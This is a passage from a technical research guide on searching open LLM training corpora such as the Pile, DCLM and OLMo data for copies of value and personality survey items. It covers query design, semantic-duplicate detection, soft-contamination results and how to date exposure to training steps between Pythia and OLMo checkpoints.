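Line breaks can cause the same problem. Most of infini-gram's indexes use the Llama 2 tokenizer, which usually includes the space before a word in the word's token. "It's" in the middle of a line and "It's" at the start of one can therefore begin with different tokens. Questionnaires often start each item on a new line, so a query for the complete item could miss those copies. Leaving out the first word of the query avoids this.

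Infini-gram mini searches characters, so a query can end in the middle of a word. For example, searching for "help the people around h" finds both the wording for women and the wording for men, along with a few unrelated phrases such as "help the people around here".

Both engines are case-sensitive. "Tends to find fault with others" and "tends to find fault with others" are different queries, and searching for only one will undercount the item. Infini-gram users can join the two versions with OR. The *API Endpoint* of infini-gram mini offers only counts and document retrieval for single strings, so researchers have to run both queries and add the counts.

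### Which training sets have an index

The table combines the lists in infini-gram's documentation, as of June 2026, and infini-gram mini's, as of July 2026.

| Text | Used for | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia | 383 billion tokens | 1.3 TB of text |
| Dolma 1.7 | A version of the first OLMo's corpus | 2.60 trillion tokens | Not listed |
| OLMo-mix-1124 | OLMo 2 pretraining | 4.58 trillion tokens | Only the DCLM part |
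| OLMo 2 Instruct data | OLMo 2 13B and 32B, all stages | 4.61 trillion tokens each | Only the DCLM part |
| DCLM-baseline | Largest part of OLMo-mix-1124 | 4.34 trillion tokens | 16.7 TB of text |
| RedPajama | Other open models | 1.39 trillion tokens | Not listed |
| C4 | Other open models | 198 billion tokens | Not listed |
| Common Crawl, January to July 2025 | Raw web text | Not listed | 65 TB of text |
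| Dolma 3 mixes | Olmo 3 | Not listed | Not listed |

The Pile has 383 billion tokens here and 334 billion in Pythia's documentation because the two use different tokenizers. Neither list has a separate index for the Pile without near-duplicates, so the counts apply only to the Pythia models that trained on the full version. Dolma has several versions, so using the Dolma 1.7 index requires checking which version the model trained on. A match in one of the Common Crawl indexes shows only that the matching page was online in 2025.

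The missing Dolma 3 index is the biggest gap, because Olmo 3 is the most capable suite with dense checkpoints. The Dolma 3 mixes are public, so a researcher with enough storage can index them. According to the Olmo 3 announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OLMoTrace works with the new models in the Ai2 Playground, a public chat site. A researcher can use it there to trace what Olmo 3-Think 32B writes about a survey item, but this doesn't show how often the item appears in the corpus.

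The OLMo 2 Instruct indexes are meant to cover pretraining, midtraining and post-training, but Liu and colleagues left out midtraining sources that were already in the pretraining data. If a web page with the PVQ was used in both stages, the index would contain it once, under pretraining. A count of zero in the midtraining part therefore doesn't rule out exposure during midtraining. To check, the researcher has to search the midtraining files directly.

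### Adding, subtracting and building indexes

Counts from separate indexes can be added if the indexes use the same tokenizer and don't overlap. Infini-gram does this internally for very large corpora, which it splits into shards and searches in parallel. Counts can also be subtracted when one dataset contains the other.

For OLMo 2, a researcher can use two free queries to count the matches that come from later training stages. The index for the 32B Instruct model has 35,153,386,430 more tokens than the one for OLMo-mix-1124. A smaller downloadable index, which holds the new midtraining sources and the post-training data, has exactly that many tokens. If a hypothetical item has 57 matches in the full index and 52 in OLMo-mix-1124, the other five come from the later stages. Reading those five pages may be easier with a local copy of the smaller index, which is 268 gibibytes and costs about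 $26 to download at the listed rate of roughly $0.09 per gigabyte.

Infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets* describes how to index text that nobody has indexed yet. The researcher saves the documents as JSONL, a format with one record per line, puts each document's text in a field named "text", and runs a single command that specifies the tokenizer, the available memory and the number of shards. The index can also store other fields, such as a web address or document number, as metadata. These are worth including because they help trace a match back to its place in the training data.

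Memory determines the number of shards. On a machine with *M* bytes of memory, each shard can have at most 0.4 × *M* tokens, and never more than about 500 billion. The finished index takes 7 bytes per token, and the temporary files take another 12 bytes per token divided by the number of shards. With 512 gibibytes of memory, Olmo 3's midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens fits in one shard. It needs about 700 gigabytes for the index and 1.2 terabytes of temporary space, which a university group could manage. The 7B model's pretraining mix, with 5.93 trillion tokens, would need 27 shards and an index of more than 41 terabytes. (These figures assume that the indexing tokenizer produces about as many tokens as Olmo 3's own.)

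Infini-gram stores each token in two bytes, so the tokenizer can have no more than 65,535 different tokens. The tokenizers for GPT-2, Llama 2 and the first OLMo are built in. For a model with a larger vocabulary, the researcher has to index the text with one of these three tokenizers.

A custom index can also cover a short stretch of training. A thousand steps of Pythia, the usual distance between two checkpoints, contain 2.1 billion tokens and need an index of only 15 gigabytes. If a researcher builds one index for every thousand steps, the sum of the first 40 counts is the number of times an item had occurred in the training batches by step 40,000. Pythia's developers released these batches as tokens, so the researcher would have to convert them back into text before using infini-gram's command. Another indexing program, tokengrams, builds its index directly from a tokenized file, and its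 documentation uses Pythia's tokenizer as the example.

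## Turning a survey into search queries and judging the matches

An index can count any string, so the researcher has to decide which strings to search for and what each match means. The standard rule developers use to check training data for leaked exams works badly on surveys, mainly because survey items are short and resemble one another.

### The standard rule for benchmarks

Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to look for 24 benchmarks in several corpora. Their program cuts each test question into windows of 50 characters, starting a new window at every word, and looks up each window in the index. The question then gets a score:

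η = (number of windows that occur at least once in the corpus) / (number of windows)

The question is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if η is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if η is 80% or more.

By this rule, 13.2% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions were dirty in the Pile and 27.7% were dirty in DCLM-baseline. GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, had no dirty questions in either corpus and four in a Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025. The rate for SQuAD, a reading test, was 2.8% in the Pile and 40.1% in DCLM-baseline. For reading tests, the program searched for the passages rather than the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a dirty entry may only mean that the corpus contains a Wikipedia article.

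None of the 24 benchmarks is a value survey. The closest is Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations. None of its questions were dirty in the Pile, and 0.5% were dirty in DCLM-baseline. These rates don't indicate how often the PVQ or the BFI occurs.

### Why the rule fails on survey items

The first item of the BFI-10, "I see myself as someone who is reserved", has 39 characters and eight words. It is too short to fill a 50-character window, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. N-gram rules have the same problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the decontamination methods in nine model reports and finds n-gram lengths from 10 to 20. An eight-word item contains no 13-gram, the most common length in those reports.

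A program could instead search for a short item as a whole. Xu and colleagues seem to have done this, because one of their dirty entries is the 28-character question "Where do you buy vegetables?" The match was a line in an unrelated dialogue.

Shorter windows also produce false matches. Every BFI item starts with the same 27 characters, "I see myself as someone who". With 20-character windows, the item about being reserved has five windows. Three lie inside the shared opening, and a fourth ends with "who is re". All four occur in another BFI item, "I see myself as someone who is relaxed, handles stress well". A corpus containing only the second item would give the first an η of 80%, which counts as dirty.

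PVQ portraits are long enough for the rule, but their wording varies too much. The women's version of item 12 has about 97 characters and ten windows, each containing "her" or "she". If the corpus contains only the men's version, no window matches and η is 0.

Even for long items, η doesn't show whether the matching windows come from the same page or how many copies of the item the data contains, and this method needs both.

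### Five queries for each item

A better approach is to run several queries for each item and compare their results.

1. Search for the full item as it appears on the official form. Nearly every match for "I see myself as someone who is reserved" should come from a copy of the BFI or a text about it. This query misses forms that give the opening words once, above a list of items.
2. Search for the item without its shared opening. This works for "tends to find fault with others". It fails for "is reserved", which also occurs in legal notices about rights.
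3. Search for wording variants. For the PVQ, these include the men's and women's versions, "It is" for "It's", and straight and curly apostrophes. Official translations and short forms of the survey need their own queries.
4. Search for two neighbouring items joined by AND. An unrelated page may contain one of the phrases by chance but is unlikely to contain both close together.
5. Search for the item together with the name of its dimension or a scoring phrase, such as "benevolence" or "reverse-scored". These matches are the most likely to contain an answer key.

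The distance between two items can also show which version of the survey a page contains. "Is reserved" and "is generally trusting" are next to each other on the BFI-10 but 16 places apart on the 44-item form. The researcher needs to know the version because scoring keys often refer to items by number, and item 2 is "is generally trusting" on the BFI-10 but "tends to find fault with others" on the 44-item form.

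A shortened query should keep the word that carries the item's meaning. "It's very important to her to" would match several portraits, while "help the people around her" is specific to item 12. For their recall tests, Han and colleagues had a psychology expert mark the most informative word in each item, and three other people repeated the task. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 for the BFI and 0.82 for the 40-item PVQ, which suggests researchers can choose these words fairly reliably.

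A page can also reveal which dimension an item measures without naming the dimension. Schwartz's definition of power includes "control or dominance over people and resources". A search for that phrase near the item about being rich would find texts that explain what the item measures, even if they include no scoring instructions.

"On the same page" is a poor standard for the last two queries because some documents are very long. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that the longest document in the Pile is an encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences with more than 28 million tokens. It could easily contain a survey phrase and the word "benevolence" in unrelated articles. Pythia trains on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the encyclopedia fills more than 13,000 sequences, and two phrases from it would rarely appear in the same one. Infini-gram's limit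 of 1,000 tokens between two strings excludes most of these unrelated matches.

### Estimating chance matches with invented items

Some matches for a survey item have nothing to do with the survey. To estimate how many, a researcher can search for invented items that keep the original's length and grammar but replace its main words with others about equally common in the corpus. For example, "is generally trusting" could become "is generally amusing" if "trusting" and "amusing" have similar counts.

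Suppose "is generally trusting" has 640 matches and 19 invented versions of it have between 10 and 120 each. Chance probably doesn't explain the higher count. If "is reserved" has 90,000 matches and its invented versions have between 40,000 and 110,000 each, the count gives no evidence that the survey is in the corpus.

With 19 invented versions, a real item has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first even if the corpus contains no copy of the survey. Across the 44 items of the BFI, that would produce about two false alarms. A researcher should therefore look for a pattern across the survey rather than rely on one item with a high count.

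The comparison assumes that the invented items sound as natural as the real ones. This is hard because psychologists deliberately use phrases that people already say. If the invented items sound odd, they will have too few matches, and the real item's count will look more suspicious than it should. A useful check is to read 50 randomly chosen matches for the real item. If 45 are unrelated to the survey, roughly 90% of its count comes from chance matches.

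Queries can also miss real copies of an item, so the researcher should check them against a complete copy of the survey found in the corpus. Every item on that page should match at least one of its queries, and any item that doesn't needs another query variant.

### Sorting the matches

Xu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the dirty benchmark questions they had found into four types. For each question, they took the window that was rarest in the corpus and gave the model the text around one of that window's matches. The percentages below don't quite add up to 100.

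| What the corpus contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the test | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Chance match | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Surveys need different categories, because they have no correct answers and a page can reveal a likely score in several ways.

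| Class of match | What the page contains | Does it link an item to an answer or score? |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey with scoring key | The items and the rule for scoring them | Yes |
| Full survey without key | The items, usually with the answer options | No, but it shows the format |
| Item quoted in a paper | One or a few items, often as examples of a dimension | Often, through the name of the dimension |
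| Published averages | Average answers or scores from a group of people | Yes |
| Printed model answers | Items with a language model's responses | Yes |
| Chance match | The same words in an unrelated text | No |

The difference matters most for pages with wrong answers. Most of the dirty GSM8K questions in the January 2025 snapshot came from a dataset that paired them with deliberately faulty solutions. Xu and colleagues classed their example as a question without the correct answer. If a similar dataset paired PVQ items with arbitrary ratings, it would count as an answer key, because a model could learn those ratings as readily as any others.

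Published survey answers from language models are a recent source of exposure. Han and colleagues cite a 2022 study that gave GPT-3 a personality test and a value survey. The Pile's text goes up to 2020, so Pythia can't have trained on that study's results, but newer models may have. A model trained on such results could learn to answer a survey the way an earlier model did.

The share of matches with answers is probably lower for surveys than for benchmarks, because psychologists often give respondents a form without the scoring key, so blank copies should be common. No one has published this share for surveys. Han and colleagues used citation counts as a rough guide to how widely each survey circulates: 12,560 for the BFI, 7,087 for the PVQ, 4,226 for the MFQ and 3,369 for the Short Dark Triad, a test of traits such as manipulativeness. But a paper can cite a survey without quoting any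 of its items, so counts of the items in the corpus would be a much better measure.

A language model can also help sort survey matches, but it needs more context than the 850 characters it received in the benchmark study. That excerpt covers about four PVQ portraits on each side of the match, so if the match is item 12, it would leave out a scoring key below the last item. The model should get the whole page or, for a very long document, a few thousand tokens.

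It should also record each feature separately, because a single page can fit several classes, as the GESIS page on the PVQ does. Identical copies of a page need to be classified only once.

### Duplicates with different wording

Exact search misses paraphrased items. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often this happens with benchmark questions in Olmo 3's training data. They define a semantic duplicate as a training text that differs in wording from a test question but teaches the model how to solve it. For example, one programming task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a differently written program that does the same thing. They call training on such texts soft contamination.

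They searched a random 1% of the pretraining and midtraining mixes, leaving out the long-context data, and all the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then compared the vector **a** of each test question with the vector **b** of each passage:

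cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common.

High similarity doesn't prove that two texts are duplicates, so the researchers also used a language model as a judge. For each question in two programming benchmarks, they selected either the top 100 passages or a random 100 from the most similar 0.1% of each dataset. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether solving the task in the passage would also solve the test question, and a stronger Gemini model checked the positive cases.

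The researchers tested the first judge on 190 pairs they labelled themselves. It recognised at least 96% of pairs with equivalent or nearly identical tasks and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It did worse when the test question was a special case of the task in the passage, missing 30.4% of these pairs in one benchmark and 16.5% in the other. The study's estimates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

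Almost no matches below a similarity of 0.35 were semantic duplicates. Duplicates became much more common between 0.4 and 0.7, and they made up 60–85% of the matches above 0.8.

The results varied widely between benchmarks:

- MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate for every test question.
- CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, had one for 75.9% of the questions. When the judge looked at only the closest passage for each question, this fell to 28.4%.
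- MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning, had none in the data searched.
- ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, had few semantic duplicates, but exact copies of at least 49.5% of its questions were in the reinforcement learning data.

The Allen Institute had reported Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score and has since fixed the leak. A survey search should include post-training data, because a search limited to the pretraining corpus would have missed these copies, which were in a reinforcement learning set of only 169,000 prompts.

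Standard decontamination caught few of the semantic duplicates. The Olmo 3 procedure caught 5.83% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones, and all the compared methods combined caught only 10.87% and 0.57%. The most common kind of duplicate was a different problem with the same underlying method. These made up 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicates and 42.9% of a sample of the MBPP ones, and they may share hardly any wording with the test.

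### What training on the duplicates did

The researchers then trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on semantic duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They used language models to generate the duplicates, which for MuSR were new mysteries with the same logical structure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the half with duplicates in the training data ("seen") and on the other half ("unseen"). A range covers several versions of the training text, and a single figure means the researchers didn't split the result.

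| Training text | MuSR, seen / unseen | ZebraLogic, seen / unseen | MBPP, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact copies, and scores rose by about 20 points on both halves of the test. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that a model improves on the rest of the same test but not on related tests. Their evidence for the lack of improvement on related tests is weaker, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related mystery test before and after training, and that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. For MBPP, semantic duplicates also raised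 the score on a related programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the generalization there doesn't look shallow.

The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because the model had already trained on many of the puzzles. Semantic duplicates barely raised the score, and the most heavily altered ones lowered it by almost 9 points.

In the random samples for MBPP, 40% of the passages in the most similar 0.1% were semantic duplicates. This suggests that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP question. In a second experiment with fewer duplicates, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 training examples with duplicates of MuSR, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through this data, Olmo 3 7B scored 62.4% on the unseen mysteries, compared with 51.0% after ten passes through clean data. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

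The paper calls this a natural rate of contamination, but the rate comes from MBPP, and the search found no duplicates of MuSR. After five passes, the two versions of Olmo 3 scored about the same on the unseen mysteries. About half of the gap after ten passes arose because the version trained on clean data got worse. The study is a preprint, and the size of the effect has varied between drafts. The abstract of an earlier version, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), reported a gain of 13–19 points on unseen questions, but its main text reported 10–11.

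The MuSR results suggest that survey items without matches may be a poor control group for items with matches. In the first MuSR experiment, training on the copies raised scores in both groups by more than 20 points, but comparing the groups would have shown a difference of less than one point. Similarly, if a model learns how to answer the PVQ from 15 of its portraits, its answers to the other six may also change.

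### Searching for paraphrased surveys

A semantic search for survey items would work better with passages of one to three sentences than with the passage lengths used in the Olmo 3 study. That study discarded passages shorter than 50 tokens, but a PVQ portrait has only about 25. Some of its passages had 2,048 tokens, and a single paraphrased portrait would have little effect on the vector of such a long text.

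A 1% sample is also too small to find rare pages reliably. If the full corpus contained 30 paraphrased copies of the PVQ, the sample would have only a 26% chance of including any of them. Processing the whole corpus would take a lot of computing time, since the 1% sample took two days on eight high-end graphics processors. A faster option is to use exact search to find pages with terms such as "Schwartz", "value survey" or "like me", then run the semantic search on only those pages.

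The researcher should also note whether a paraphrase reverses the item. "She rarely criticises anyone" has nearly the opposite meaning of "tends to find fault with others", but an embedding model may give the two a high similarity because they share a topic. In the Olmo 3 data, 1.6% of the CodeForces duplicates and 4.1% of the sampled MBPP duplicates stated the opposite problem. Reversing a programming task leaves the solution essentially the same, but agreement with a reversed survey item implies a low score instead of a high one.

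### When a duplicate is just moral talk

A more basic problem is deciding what counts as a duplicate. The definition in the Olmo 3 study depends on solving a task, but a survey item has nothing to solve. A looser definition would include any text that expresses the same preference as the item, but such texts are common in ordinary writing.

PVQ item 12 describes a person who wants to help the people around her. If a website reworded this portrait and asked visitors to rate how similar they are to the person, it would clearly be paraphrasing the survey. An obituary might recall that a woman always looked after her neighbours, and an advice columnist might tell a reader to take better care of his friends. Both express much the same value as item 12 without being leaked surveys, and a model could develop a disposition towards benevolence from texts like these.

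Cosine similarity can't separate these cases reliably. Han and colleagues compared survey items with short definitions of the dimensions they measure. The average similarity was 0.41 for the 40-item PVQ, compared with 0.32 for the BFI and 0.19 for the Short Dark Triad. A plain definition of a value is therefore already fairly close to a PVQ item, even though it copies none of the wording. (These numbers come from a different embedding model from the one in the Olmo 3 study, so a threshold from one study can't be used in the other.)

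A high threshold would miss many paraphrased surveys, but a low one would count the obituary and the advice column as contamination. A researcher could then attribute a rise in the benevolence score to contamination when the model had simply trained on more text that praises kindness. As the threshold drops, the additional matches at some point stop being evidence of a leaked test and are evidence only of the values in the training data.

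This is less of a problem for exams. In the Olmo 3 study, training on texts that resembled the test questions but didn't duplicate them did not substantially improve any score. Values may differ, because a story about kindness could make kind answers more likely without resembling any survey item.

A passage's form is a better guide than its meaning to whether it comes from a survey. It probably does if it asks the reader to rate a statement, includes several items in their original order, or attaches a score or dimension to an item. The researcher can use semantic search to collect candidates and then have a judge check them for these signs. Passages that express the value an item measures but have none of the signs belong in a separate count, because they may cause a real change in the model's disposition.

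## Placing matches before and between checkpoints

A corpus index can find a page that contains PVQ item 12 and its scoring key, but not the step at which the model trained on it. The timing matters because a page first used at step 50,000 cannot have caused a rise in the benevolence score at step 40,000. To find the step, the researcher has to retrace how the training program processed the text.

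### From a document to a training step

The training program converts each document into tokens, adds a marker token at the end, and joins the documents into one stream. It cuts this stream into sequences of equal length (2,048 tokens for Pythia and the first OLMo), shuffles them, and trains the model on them in the new order, one batch per step. To find the step at which the model saw a match, a researcher needs to know which sequence contains the match and where that sequence falls in the shuffled order.

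The rest is division. Pythia uses 1,024 sequences per step, so

batch number = *n* / 1,024, rounded down

where *n* is the sequence's place in the shuffled order and both numbers start at zero. Suppose a page with item 12 is in sequence 41,234,567. Dividing by 1,024 gives batch 40,268. The checkpoint at step 40,000 comes after batches 0 to 39,999, so the model trained on this page between the checkpoints at steps 40,000 and 41,000.

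The batch number is exact, but the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. By the next one, at step 41,000, the model has trained on another 731 batches, or about 1.5 billion tokens, and any effect of the page may have partly faded. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) accept this limit in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* and treat the 1,000 batches between two Pythia checkpoints as if the model had trained on them all at once.

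### Looking up batches in Pythia

The software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces EleutherAI's instructions for looking up Pythia's training data. The researcher downloads a "preshuffled" dataset, merges its files with a script, and runs a program called the batch viewer, specifying the first and last training steps to look up. The program saves the sequences from those steps as lists of token numbers, which the researcher converts back into text. EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* dataset is about 600 gigabytes, split into 21 files of up to 30 gigabytes each.

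EleutherAI also distributes files labelled "idxmaps", which are easy to mistake for the preshuffled ones. They contain tokenized documents that have not yet been cut into sequences, so a document's position in these files doesn't indicate when the model trained on it. According to EleutherAI, the researcher has to load them with the original training library's dataset code, which repeats the cutting and shuffling. EleutherAI also recommends downloading the prepared files rather than tokenizing the Pile again, because a new copy might not preserve the order.

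For the version of the Pile without near-duplicates, Pietro Lesci has published the same sequences as a table with a batch number beside each one. A researcher who finds the page in this table doesn't need to do any further calculation.

Checkpoint names also don't always match the actual training step. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite after finding inconsistencies, but the original models are still available with "v0" in their names. Three of the v0 sizes used batches twice as large, so EleutherAI renamed their checkpoints to make the same label always mean the same number of training tokens. For example, the "step1000" checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter v0 model comes from step 500. Counting tokens instead of steps avoids the problem.

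A researcher can check that the data order matches the checkpoints by measuring the probability the model assigns to the training sequences. Lesci and colleagues found that Pythia models assign a higher probability to sequences at the first checkpoint after training on them, and that this rise exceeds any change on held-out text. If a sample of sequences from steps 40,000 to 41,000 shows no such rise at step 41,000, the researcher may have the wrong files or the wrong checkpoints. The sample must be large because the effect on a single sequence is noisy.

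### Looking up batches in OLMo

For the first OLMo models, the order of the training data is in separate files. AI2's *OLMo* repository links to one file for each pass through the data, so the 7B model, which began a second pass, has two. Each file lists sequence numbers in training order, and the first 2,048 entries make up the first batch.

The repository includes code that takes a batch number and returns the tokens in that batch. To date a match, the researcher has to go from the sequence to the batch, by finding the sequence's number in the run's saved list of the training order and dividing its place by 2,048, the number of sequences in a batch. For example, if the match is in sequence 512,000,000 and that sequence is at place 300,000,000 in the list, it was in batch 146,484. A list for 2 trillion tokens has almost a billion entries and takes up about 4 gigabytes, so an ordinary computer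 can search it. If a run's saved list is missing, an inspection script in the repository can rebuild the order.

For later models, the researcher may have to rebuild the order of the training data from the random seed. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this for the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B. They wanted to repeat the official run with a small number of documents swapped in, so they needed the position of each of its 12.2 million sequences. The stage has 23,852 steps of 512 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long. An audit after training confirmed the data order and the positions of the inserted documents. The released data, code and seed are therefore enough to identify which step of this stage contains a match.

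Other software can read the Olmo 3 data, but it may use a different order. In MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, the text used at each step depends only on the seed, the step and the part of the data assigned to each machine. This makes it easy to find when a new MaxText run used a given text. It doesn't show when the Allen Institute's own run used that text unless someone has checked that the two orders match.

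### Finding the right sequence

A match in infini-gram doesn't come with a Pythia sequence number, because the index uses its own tokenizer and document order. To find where the page falls in training, the researcher has to search the training-order files for a passage from it. The OLMoTrace display of Liu and colleagues shows 80 tokens around each match, which is usually enough for this search. If the corpus contains twelve copies of a handout, the search returns twelve positions in the training order. To locate one particular copy, the researcher has to include something unique to that page in the query, such as a course number in its heading.

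If the list of queries is fixed, a program can search for every item in one pass through the files and record the sequence number of each match. At 1.2 gigabytes per second, a disk can read Pythia's 600 gigabytes in just over eight minutes. Converting the tokens back into text takes longer, but it avoids missing matches at line breaks.

A researcher who expects to add queries later can instead index each 1,000-step interval separately and read its count directly. The indexes for all 143 Pythia intervals would take up about 2.1 terabytes.

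The researcher needs to search intervals in which the score stayed flat, as well as the one in which it jumped, to see whether they contain just as many survey pages. Indexing the extra intervals takes more space, but 2.1 billion tokens will often contain something related to values, so finding it in the interval with the jump proves little without that comparison.

### Defining exposure

Let *E*ᵢ(*t*) be the number of matches of item *i* that the model had trained on by step *t*. The exposure between checkpoints *a* and *b* is the increment

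Δ*E*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ(*b*) − *E*ᵢ(*a*)

If item 12 has matches in batches 12,400, 40,268 and 40,911, its exposure is 1 at step 40,000 and 3 at step 41,000, so the increment is 2. The researcher should exclude chance matches and keep separate totals for pages with and without an answer key.

Biderman and colleagues used the same kind of count to study arithmetic and trivia questions. For each Pythia checkpoint they tested, they counted how often the relevant terms had occurred in the training data up to that step. A count over the whole corpus would have been the same for every checkpoint, including the untrained model.

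Different items' exposures are rarely independent. A page with all 21 PVQ portraits raises every item's exposure in the same step, or in two steps if a cut divides the page. If the corpus has three such pages and no other matches, there are about three dates to compare with the scores, however many items the survey has.

### How copies spread across the intervals

Shuffling makes it possible to predict how an item's matches will spread across training. Suppose the training run includes *c* copies of an item on separate pages, and one checkpoint interval covers a fraction *f* of the run. Each copy has a probability *f* of falling in that interval, so the number of copies in it approximately follows a binomial distribution:

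P(Δ*E* = *k*) = C(*c*, *k*) *f* ᵏ (1 − *f*)ᶜ⁻ᵏ

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *c*. The mean is *cf* and the standard deviation is √(*cf*(1 − *f*)).

Pythia has 143 intervals of 1,000 steps, so *f* = 1/143. If a match has 20 copies, each interval contains 20/143 copies on average, or about 0.14, and the chance that a given interval contains none is (142/143)²⁰, or about 87%.

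| Copies in the run | Mean per interval | Standard deviation | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 87% |
| 200 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 70 | 8.3 | Almost zero |

The dates are most informative for rare items. An item with 20 copies has no matches in most intervals, so the researcher can compare the few intervals that contain a copy with the rest. If an item has only one copy, every checkpoint falls either before or after the exposure.

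An item with 10,000 copies gains about 70 matches in nearly every interval. Halfway through training, its exposure is about 5,000, with a standard deviation of only 50. Its exposure grows almost linearly, as does the number of training tokens. If the benevolence score also rises steadily, we can't tell from the counts whether the item or the rest of the training data caused the rise. The small differences between intervals still provide some information, but 78 matches in an interval instead of 70 are unlikely to visibly change the score.

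Dating each match within a stage therefore helps little for common items. A researcher can learn more by comparing items with very different counts or by deliberately changing the training data.

The binomial formula depends on thorough shuffling. The data loader in OLMo-core, the Allen Institute's training library, offers three ways to shuffle (*Source code for olmo_core.data.composable.data_loader*). The first shuffles all the sources as one large pool, which fits the formula. The second shuffles within each source and then puts the sources one after another. If most copies of the PVQ are in academic papers, this method would put those copies in one part of training. The third shuffles each source separately and then interleaves them. The researcher should check which method the run used before relying on the formula.

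### Other orders for the same data

Pythia, like OLMo 2's midtraining, has runs with different data orders. EleutherAI trained five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine additional seeds, so each size has ten versions. The dataset *pile preshuffled seeds* includes the files needed to rebuild ten data orders.

Those files contain 147,164,160 sequences, but 143,000 training steps use only the first 146,432,000. The model never trains on the last 0.5% of sequences in the training order, so a page there adds no exposure.

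A page that occurs once has a 1 in 143 chance of falling in the same interval in two given runs, so if a score change follows the page in most of the ten runs, other text is unlikely to explain it. However, models this small may not be able to answer a questionnaire sensibly.

EleutherAI also released versions of the 160-million-parameter model that differ only in their random starting weights. All of them train on the page at the same step. Comparing them can show whether a score change at that step recurs across versions, but not which of the interval's million sequences caused it.

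### Why exposure differs from the corpus count

The number of copies in a stored corpus can differ from the number a model trained on, because a training run may skip some of the text and repeat the rest. The standard Pythia run covers about 90% of the Pile. Of 20 stored copies, the model would train on 18 on average, with about a 12% chance of training on all 20.

The run without near-duplicates, by contrast, repeats some of its data. Its 207 billion tokens fill about 98,700 steps, after which the program starts reading them again. A page with one stored copy comes up once in the first pass and has about a 45% chance of coming up again before training ends. Lesci and colleagues stop their main analysis at step 95,000, which they give as the end of the first pass. Near that boundary, looking up each match is safer than inferring from the step number whether it is a first or second reading.

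Developers also repeat, or "upsample", selected documents. Biderman and colleagues mention that certain subsets of the Pile are upsampled. Olmo 3's mix also repeats the best web pages. A search of the source data finds only one copy of a repeated page, but a search of the training batches finds every point in training at which the page appeared.

Text can also appear again in midtraining. Banaei and colleagues took some of their test documents from Wikipedia pages that were in both the pretraining and midtraining data of OLMo 2. If one of those pages quoted a PVQ item, the item's exposure count would be at least 2. An index that left out the repeated midtraining text would miss the later exposure, which is closer to the finished model.

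### When a cut separates items from their key

Even if the model trained on a whole page, it may not have linked an item to its score, because the two can fall in different sequences, which the model processes separately. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* lists split documents as a drawback of joining all the text and cutting it at fixed lengths.

After shuffling, those two sequences may be 100,000 steps apart. One might contain the 21 portraits and the other a line saying that items 12 and 18 measure benevolence. The second sequence connects benevolence with two numbers, but the statements those numbers refer to are not in the model's context.

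A split is more likely the farther apart the item and the key are. If the text from the start of the item to the end of the key has *s* tokens and each sequence has *L* tokens, a cut falls inside that text with a probability of about *s*/*L*, as long as *s* is smaller than *L*. When *s* is 600, this is 29% with Pythia's 2,048-token sequences, 15% with the 4,096-token sequences of OLMo 2's midtraining, and 7% with the 8,192-token sequences in MaxText's Olmo 3 example. In a thesis with the scoring key 30 pages after the questionnaire, a split is almost certain at all three lengths.

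A cut can also split an item. This happens to about 1% of 25-token portraits in Pythia, and a search of individual sequences will miss the split ones.

OLMo-core also offers "document packing", which fits whole documents into sequences and splits only those that are too long. Another option, intra-document masking, stops the model from using one document when it processes the next in the same sequence. Masking prevents the model from linking a scoring key to an unrelated questionnaire before it, but doesn't repair a split page.

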